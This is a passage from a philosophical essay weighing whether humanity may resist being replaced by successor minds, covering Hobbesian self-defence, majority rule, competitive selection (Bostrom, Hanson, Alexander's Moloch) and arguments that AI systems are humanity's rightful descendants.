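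Philosophers have defended almost every possible answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler case, in which an engineer is about to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards a workman. Steinhoff thinks the workman may kill the engineer, even though the five will die. Quong thinks he may do so at least when this doesn't stop the five from being saved. McMahan thinks he may jam the switch but not kill anyone. Helen Frowe thinks he may not even jam the switch. She argues that the engineer is morally required to save the five, and that morality can't require her to do this and also permit the workman to prevent it.

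Quong's permission to protect one's own life also covers less than the woman might want. McMahan points out that if she may protect her child in the same way, the reason must be her relation to the child, which differs from her relation to herself. That reason would not easily extend to killing for the sake of human beings who will live in a thousand years.

### Hobbes on the right nobody gives up

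A much older argument starts from what people could have agreed to. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), held that people without a government have a right to do anything they think will keep them alive, and that they escape the resulting war by giving up most of this right to a ruler. But they keep the right to resist anyone who tries to kill them. Teaching notes from Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) set out the argument in steps:

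1. People can give up a right only by a voluntary action.
2. An action is voluntary only if it aims at some good for the person who does it.
3. Nobody can aim at some good for themselves by giving up the right to resist punishment.
4. So nobody can give up that right.

The second step is doubtful, since people sometimes knowingly die for others. A villager might decide to let the bomb fall because 100 lives matter more to her than her own. Hobbes is more convincing if we take him to mean that nobody should assume others have agreed to die.

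Hobbes applied the right of self-defense even to criminals. A ruler may execute a man who deserves it, and the man may fight the executioner. In Hohfeld's terms, each has a liberty, and neither has a claim that the other stop. Steinhoff, in *Self-Defense as Claim Right, Liberty, and Act-Specific Agent-Relative Prerogative*, argues that victims of attack also have a claim, because a law forbidding them to defend themselves would wrong them.

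Hobbes's right of self-defence is narrow. Nobody may resist the ruler to save someone else, because Hobbes thought no government could protect its people if they did this. Rebels who all face execution may defend one another, but if the ruler offers them a pardon, those who fight on can no longer claim self-defence.

Forced Replacement threatens everyone alive, so on Hobbes's view they could all resist it together. But if the maximisers then offered to let everyone live out a normal life and bring in the successors afterwards, the offer would be much like a pardon, and anyone who kept fighting would need some other justification. Hobbes's argument therefore justifies the woman in defending her life, but not in defending the future she prefers.

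### Necessity and proportionality

Even someone with a right to defend herself may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if no less harmful method would work, and proportionate only if the harm it does isn't excessive compared with the harm it prevents. How these conditions apply to forced Replacement depends on whether never existing is a loss.

If it isn't, the successors lose nothing under Continuation, and the maximiser is attacking people without preventing harm to anyone. The woman may then kill him if she has to, and probably many of his helpers too, just as most of us think one innocent person may kill several members of a gang trying to murder her.

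The maximiser's sincerity complicates this. McMahan thinks people can lose their right to live by knowingly risking harm to others, even if they aren't to blame for the danger they cause. Quong thinks people lose it when they treat others as if they had no rights. David Clark objects that Quong's account excuses someone who wrongly believes he is choosing the lesser evil, since such a person accepts that his victims have rights but thinks something more important overrides them. A sincere maximiser could think the same way, and on Quong's account the woman would then have to rely on her permission to favour her own life.

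If never existing is a loss, the maximiser is more like the airmen, except that he creates 200,000 successors for each whole life he takes, while they save 20 people for each one they kill. At that ratio, McMahan's limit might forbid people even to jam the doors. The woman can reply that the civilians are alive and about to die, and that failing to create someone is less serious than letting someone die. But it would have to be 10,000 times less serious to make 200,000 successors equivalent to 20 people saved.

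Necessity depends partly on the chances of success. If killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving your life and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, you may kill him. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, perhaps you may not kill him. So the woman should disable the maximiser's machines instead of shooting him if that is likely to work, but she needn't risk her life trying to persuade him if that will almost certainly fail.

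She may also have thrown away a peaceful solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who destroys his own Taser and then says he had no choice but to use his gun. She is a little like him if she refused to share the galaxies when sharing would have prevented the attack. The Finns weren't like him, because the land the Soviets wanted was theirs. The galaxies belong to nobody yet, so she has less excuse for turning down a fair division of them.

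In peaceful Replacement, nobody is about to lose any part of their life. An engineer who builds successors with her own money isn't attacking anyone, and killing her would be murder. Loyalty like that of the resisters in Williams's story about the aliens doesn't change that. Even if the engineer did the woman some minor wrong, lethal force would be disproportionate, like using a flamethrower on someone who is about to slap you for spilling tomato juice on her carpet.

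The woman could use considerable force to stop anyone secretly sterilising people, but if people decide not to have children, she has nobody to resist. She can try to change their minds, and she can have children herself.

### If the other side has the same permission

Any general permission to defend a preference also applies to people with the opposite preference. If the woman may defend Continuation, it seems the maximiser may defend Replacement.

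The two sides aren't in quite the same position in forced Replacement. She is defending her life, while he wants to create people who don't yet exist and so can't be in danger. Quong's permission wouldn't allow him to start the attack. But if he hasn't lost his right to live, and she shoots at him only because she may favour her own life, he may shoot back for the same reason. Once the successors exist, they have lives to defend too, and people who tried to wipe them out to bring back Continuation would be the attackers.

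In peaceful Replacement, the symmetry is complete. Each side may argue, vote, bargain and refuse to help.

One reply is that permissions can conflict. McMahan gives an example in which two people each seem justified in trying to kill the other. Guards at the Colosseum will kill two prisoners unless the prisoners fight each other to the death. It is better for one to live than for both to die, so each may try to win. The permissions of Hobbes's condemned man and his executioner also conflict, as do those of two shops competing for the same customers. The symmetry therefore doesn't show that the woman lacks a permission. It does mean that the stronger side will win, and she may have no complaint if that is the maximiser.

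A second reply is that conflicts like these are the reason people need fair procedures. McMahan thinks the best solution for the two prisoners might be to toss a coin, if the guards would let them. Hobbes argued similarly that no one is safe as long as everyone claims a right to everything, so each person should settle for as much freedom against others as he would allow them against himself. He added that nobody has to do this unless others do too, since anyone who gave up his rights while others kept theirs would make himself their prey.

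The two replies are compatible. The case for a procedure is strong in peaceful Replacement, where both sides want to decide something that neither owns. It is much weaker in forced Replacement. A coin toss is fair to two prisoners who would otherwise both die, but the maximiser can leave the woman alone and still live, so she has no reason to risk her life on a coin toss.

### When an outvoted person has to accept the result

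Voting is the most familiar fair procedure. Hobbes wrote that when a group chooses a ruler by majority, "he that dissented must now consent with the rest", or the rest may justly destroy him. He thought the dissenter had agreed to this by joining the group. He also thought that if people could reject the result whenever they believed the ruler had broken the agreement, nobody could settle the dispute and they would go back to fighting.

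Most people have never made an agreement like that, but a milder argument doesn't require one. If the woman had the same vote as everyone else and expects others to accept the result when she wins, she treats them unfairly by defying it when she loses. This argument applies only to matters a majority has a right to decide. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drunk man is beating his five adult children. Four of them ask you not to intervene, and the fifth asks for help. Many people think you may use force to protect the fifth despite the majority, because basic rights limit what majorities can decide. Similarly, if everyone but the woman in a world of 10 billion people voted for forced Replacement, the others could agree to give up half of their own lives but not half of hers.

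Even Hobbes would let her resist. He held that people owe a ruler obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them, and that they keep the right to defend their own lives against him.

A majority has more authority over peaceful Replacement. It could decide whether to spend public money on successors, what legal rights to give them, and how to divide the distant galaxies. The woman should normally accept these decisions, even if they make the human share of the future much smaller than she hoped.

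But a majority couldn't forbid her to have children. Suppose 7 billion people voted to end the human line, while the other 3 billion wanted to continue it. The majority could stop having children themselves, but they could prevent the minority from having children only by assaulting them. If they respected the minority's rights, the human line would go on, and the future would be divided, with human beings and successors living alongside each other.

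Losing a vote is also easier to accept when there will be another. If a majority gave successors permanent control of everything outside the solar system, people who voted against it could never reverse the decision. That is a good reason to demand more than a bare majority, or to wait before voting. If a narrow majority went ahead anyway, the woman could fairly call the procedure bad and refuse to help carry out the decision. But she would have no right to kill anyone over it as long as nobody threatened her or her family.

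## Whether preferences that cost growth can survive competition

A preference can disappear even if nobody votes against it or attacks the people who hold it. If acting on it slows their growth, their neighbours may outgrow them. People who want competition to settle the future often treat the prediction that selection will remove such preferences as if it showed that whatever selection favours is right. Someone can accept the prediction and reject that judgement, as a doctor may expect a disease to spread without approving of it.

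### How fast a slower group falls behind

Suppose that two groups have everything between them, and that the slower one starts with a share *s*<sub>0</sub>. Its output grows at a rate *g*, and the other group's grows at *g* + *d*. After *t* years, the slower group's output is proportional to *s*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gt*</sup> and the faster group's to (1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>)*e*<sup>(*g*+*d*)*t*</sup>. When we divide the first by the total, *g* cancels out:

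*s*(*t*) = *s*<sub>0</sub> / (*s*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>)*e*<sup>*dt*</sup>)

Only the gap between the growth rates matters. The table shows what happens to a group that starts with half of everything.

| Years | Share if it grows 0.1 points a year more slowly | Share if it grows 1 point a year more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 200 | 45.0% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 37.8% | 0.7% |
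| 1,000 | 26.9% | 0.005% |

A group with 0.7% of the world's output needn't be poor. If it grew at 1% a year, it would still produce about 145 times as much as it did at the start. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two ways for one group to outcompete another. The losing group may run out of resources and die out, or it may keep what it has and become an ever smaller part of a growing world. Bostrom thought even the second outcome would be a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that could have served better purposes. Someone who only wants human beings to continue could accept it if the winners left them alone, but Bostrom doubted that they would in the long run.

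The formula also assumes that there is always more to claim. If resources are finite, secure property can matter more than the growth rate. Suppose output has the same limit as before, a million times its present level. If the two groups, growing at 1% and 2% a year, draw on the same unclaimed resources, they claim everything in about 730 years, and the slower group has 0.07% of it from then on. But if each group owns half of the resources from the start and can defend them, the slower group also ends up with half of everything, though it takes longer to get there.

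People can also abandon the preferences they were raised with. Quiverfull, a Christian movement in the United States, encourages very large families. If 2% of a population had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, that group would make up more than half of the population within three generations. But if four-fifths of their children left the movement, each couple would have on average only 1.6 children who stayed, and the movement would shrink. A preference can survive low birth rates among the people who hold it if enough outsiders adopt it.

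### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous than hunter-gatherers and tended to beat them in fights over territory. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it.

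Bostrom imagined two ways something similar could happen to minds running on computers. In one, minds save effort by hiring specialist programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their personal decisions. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so they gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and very complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In the other, the workers are conscious but do only repetitive work, because art, friendship and games no longer help anyone compete.

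Bostrom thought average income now stays above subsistence partly because our desires don't suit modern conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men do. Children also take years to grow up, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations and make people richer. But a digital mind could copy itself almost instantly. If nothing restrained copying, the population could double within days, and average income would fall to bare subsistence.

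Bostrom doubted that play would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. He argued that minds that copy themselves don't need to court anyone, and that they may have more efficient ways to prove their quality, just as lenders already trust a bank statement more than an expensive watch.

He wasn't predicting either scenario, but wanted to shake people's confidence that evolution will keep producing good things because it has so far. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to think about the question would be living on one of the others.

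These scenarios are as bad for the maximiser as for the woman who prefers Continuation. Giving each successor a good life uses resources that a competitor could use for growth. If competition removes every preference that slows growth, it removes his too, and the successors who win may have no welfare at all.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled how competition might shape the settlement of space. Colonists send "seeds" from star to star, and each new colony sends out more. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. If colonists differ enough in what they want and the process lasts long enough, the leading edge will belong to the descendants of those who moved fastest, whatever the founders intended. Life there is wasteful, since on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony.

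Hanson compared the colonisation process to a wildfire that turns "most easy kindling into a residue of charcoal and ash". Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. But fast colonists would leave some resources behind, because those that take a long time to exploit wouldn't be worth their time. Hanson admitted that he had said little about slower colonists with other preferences, or about whether colonies might coordinate.

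### Expanding first and spending later

Other preferences can survive even in a race like this. Assadi traces the argument to Carl Shulman, who published it in 2012. Suppose that one civilisation wants to fill the stars with happy people, while its rival wants only to spread. The first can spread just as fast as its rival and wait until there is nothing left to claim before creating any happy people. Its probes must carry a few extra instructions about what to do at the end, but they already carry so much information that this might slow them by only one part in a trillion. By the time the rival's probes had gone 10 billion light years, the first civilisation's would be about a hundredth of a light year behind.

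In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually decide the race. But the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race ends while the gap is still trivial. In the formula, *d* stays close to zero because nobody acts on a preference that would slow growth until growth has stopped. *Space races* gives another reason to expect less selection than Hanson's model predicts. If probes travel very long distances at a time, there are few generations of colonies over which selection can act.

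Under this strategy, the happy civilisation has to keep its values for billions of years without acting on them, then defend its galaxies against anyone who would rather go on fighting. Hanson has accepted that this could work for colonists with enough foresight and self-control. Computers can check copies against one another, which should prevent most accidental changes. But Bostrom pointed out that minds also change by learning, and by combining with other minds in ways nobody can fully predict. A society could prevent this only by banning experiment and growth, and he thought such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

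Waiting also suits some preferences much better than others. A person who wants a great many happy people to exist can wait for them, but one who wants her village to keep its language needs people to go on speaking it, even if the wait lasts a billion years. The woman who prefers Continuation is somewhere in between. Machines could claim distant stars for later human use while people on Earth lived as they liked, but those people, and whatever else she wants to preserve about their way of life, would have to last throughout the race.

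### Limiting the race

Assadi lists three things that might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. States could achieve the same by agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors, as the most isolated Andaman Islanders could before farming peoples had ships that could reach them. If competition is bound to prevail without any of these, and humanity doesn't die out first, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

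P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

As an illustration, someone who put these at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of the danger. To dismiss it, a person would have to be very confident in at least one safeguard.

Scott Alexander illustrated the problem in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) with imaginary rats on an island who have plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Rats who give up art to look for food survive slightly more often, and eventually no rat makes any art, though none of them wanted that. He found the same pattern in arms races and in firms that would like to pay higher wages but can't afford to unless their competitors do too. He named the pattern after Moloch, the god to whom people sacrificed their children in return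 for victory.

Alexander also explained why things aren't already that bad. We have more resources than we need to survive, and even a cruel employer gets less work out of people who can't sleep. Competition often rewards giving people what they want. A coffee plantation has to please its customers and offer wages that workers will accept. But if a machine can pick coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer has to care what the workers want. Alexander feared that technology would weaken all these protections, and concluded that something, perhaps a superintelligent machine, has to rise above the competition and look after human values.

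*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that everyone is wholly selfish, and that assuming 95% selfishness would be enough to change the conclusion. This is plausible where people can see who cheats and refuse to deal with them, but less so where cheats can multiply without anyone else's cooperation, because even a tiny advantage then compounds.

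Bostrom proposed changing what competition rewards. A government could tax the hiring of mindless programs and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he argued that the plan would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This might be a world government, a stable alliance or a widely shared moral code, if it could enforce itself. Its rules could leave people free to live in many different ways, and even allow some creatures with no inner life to do useful work.

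Agreements are hard to make binding. Suppose two countries both think that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by dividing what they are disputing 60 to 40, but the stronger country might then use its larger share to demand more. To discourage this, each could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the agreement. Machines might also monitor compliance, but their software could be rigged. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which contestants had to write honest-looking software for checking nuclear warheads that would secretly cheat. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

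In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. But more coordination isn't always better. Assadi warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no neighbours to challenge it, and Bostrom accepted that his own proposal could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. A government set up to protect human variety could therefore end up destroying it. A central ruler wouldn't necessarily be free from competition either, since dictators have to keep generals and officials loyal or lose power to someone who will.

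### From "is selected" to "should be preferred"

None of this shows that a preference is wrong because it loses out in competition. Bostrom imagined a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than we are, but hardly anyone would call that outcome good. Assadi likewise calls fitness and desirability different properties. They may often go together, but someone who thinks they always do has to explain why.

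Hanson comes close to such an explanation in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he argues against people who fear that AI systems will displace humanity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's "genes" are whatever parts of them shape their own and their descendants' behaviour.
2. For at least the last 10,000 years, most human "genes" in this sense have been cultural.
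3. AI systems inherit our culture, including our music, our laws and our sense of humour, so they are literally our descendants.
4. Natural selection favours instincts that make creatures support their descendants, even strange ones.
5. So an instinct to fight AI systems for being strange is an evolutionary mistake.

He compares people who want to hold AI back with someone who would forbid anyone to leave Earth, in case the people in space one day outnumber those at home.

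This argument has some force against someone who distrusts AI out of a vague instinct. But the fourth step is about which instincts tend to spread, and that alone gives nobody a reason to have them. Most men make an "evolutionary mistake" whenever they don't donate to a sperm bank, and we don't think they ought to donate. The argument also relies heavily on its broad definition of genes, which makes successors our descendants if they carry on human culture. The same definition would make a stranger who learned my jokes partly my descendant. A woman who wants great-grandchildren isn't confused about biology if descendants of this kind don't satisfy her.

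Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress, especially in AI, appeals to physics instead. Its founders argued in 2022 that matter tends to organise itself into structures that better capture usable energy and give it off as heat. They counted life, markets and machine intelligence among these structures and concluded that people should go along with the process. On its website, quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?*, the movement comes close to successionism when it professes "faith in the adaptation process" and says "We have no affinity for biological humans".

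A physical law can't support either side of a moral dispute. If a law makes some future inevitable, there is no point in urging people to comply. If it describes only a tendency, people can work against it, as they do when they pump water uphill. A forest fire turns usable energy into heat much faster than a living forest does, but nobody considers that a reason to start one.

A more modest argument is that a custom that has lasted for centuries has probably helped people in some way, even if they can't say how, so they should be careful about giving it up. But what survival shows depends on why something survived. A restaurant's survival is evidence that its food is good if it survived because people liked the food, but not if it survived by burning down its rivals. The future competition that Bostrom and Hanson describe would reward fast copying or fast travel, so winning would show only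 that the winners were good at those.

The prediction can still affect what people should do. If a woman wants humanity to survive, but her way of pursuing this would cause it to die out, she has a reason to do something else. That reason comes from what she already wants, so it doesn't give her grounds to want what her competitors want.

### Cultural drift

Hanson himself has become much more worried about the future in recent years. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he argued that evolution between species does more to make them well adapted than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. For most of history there were many cultures, and those with harmful habits tended to fail. In the last couple of centuries the number of cultures has fallen sharply, and there is less famine and war to weed out the failures. Much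 cultural change now happens within a few very large cultures, where it faces little competition. The introduction to an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, sums up his view that cultural evolution is "humanity's superpower" and that we have broken it.

Low birth rates are his main example. He expects that if they persist, small, isolated groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually replace the culture that most of us live in. Critics call this a naive extrapolation that would break down within decades, and the Quiverfull figures show how much the outcome depends on whether children stay in the group. But even the possibility is a problem for anyone who thinks that competition favours economic growth. The Amish limit their use of modern technology, so if they replaced the mainstream culture, competition would have favoured large families over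 the growth that Cowen wants to maximise.

According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson used to see a vast and bright future, if not for biological humans then for their artificial descendants. Now he writes that he will stay loyal to his loved ones, but "I can't stay loyal to my culture". His positions are consistent if he objects only to change that competition hasn't tested. Yet he is plainly alarmed at what may happen to civilisation, which shows that he wants something to last, whereas natural selection has no preferences.

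### The argument from ancestors

Hanson has a separate argument for letting the future go its own way, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases from several conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson argues that our ancestors would have disliked much of what we have become, because we have stopped worshipping their gods, we talk back to our elders, and we care more about romance than about family duty. If they had fixed the future to their taste, we would be worse off. They took the risk of letting us be different, so it seems unfair for us to refuse our descendants the same freedom.

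The AI researcher Katja Grace answered that people have reason to preserve whatever they value. Hanson asked how she would decide what that was. Someone may not mind if a song disappears as long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as there is music, and it is hard to say where to stop. He also asked her to imagine people in 1960 trying to decide what all future computers could be like. She pointed out that they did build the computers they wanted at the time. He agreed, but said they hadn't tried to constrain all later computers.

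The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the history. He thought an average ancient Greek would like much about our world after the first shock, and that many people who once accepted slavery would reject it on reflection. If so, the past shows that people can come to approve of changes within human life, but it is weaker evidence about successors who might share few of our reasons for approving of anything.

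Asking only the people who end up existing is also suspicious. We are glad that our ancestors didn't stop us, but if they had, the people living now would probably be glad of that. Almost any future could pass this test, including one full of minds that love repetitive work. The argument needs some standard besides the satisfaction of whoever ends up existing. Freedom is a plausible one, since a person whose parents have settled everything for her has less of a life of her own, even if they made sure she would like it.

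On that standard, the argument counts heavily against locking the future in, that is, making a preference impossible for later people to reverse. It doesn't count against having preferences or acting on them. Slavery ended partly because abolitionists wanted later people to live without it, and argued, organised and sometimes fought for that. Our ancestors also taught their children languages, religions and crafts, and the children kept some of these and dropped others.

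So by this argument, a woman does nothing wrong if she brings up children, teaches them what she loves and votes to keep humanity in existence, but it would be wrong for her to program a machine to keep all later generations exactly as people are today. Hanson fears a global version of this, in which people coordinate so well to prevent unwelcome change that humanity stays in the solar system and slowly decays.

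But Replacement also cannot be reversed. Once the last human has died, no later generation can choose to continue humanity, whereas people in Continuation could still choose to create successors. A colonisation race would also close off choices, because whoever reached a galaxy first might keep it forever. Someone who cares about fairness to descendants therefore has a reason to delay both, at least until people find a way to do them that leaves later generations something to decide.
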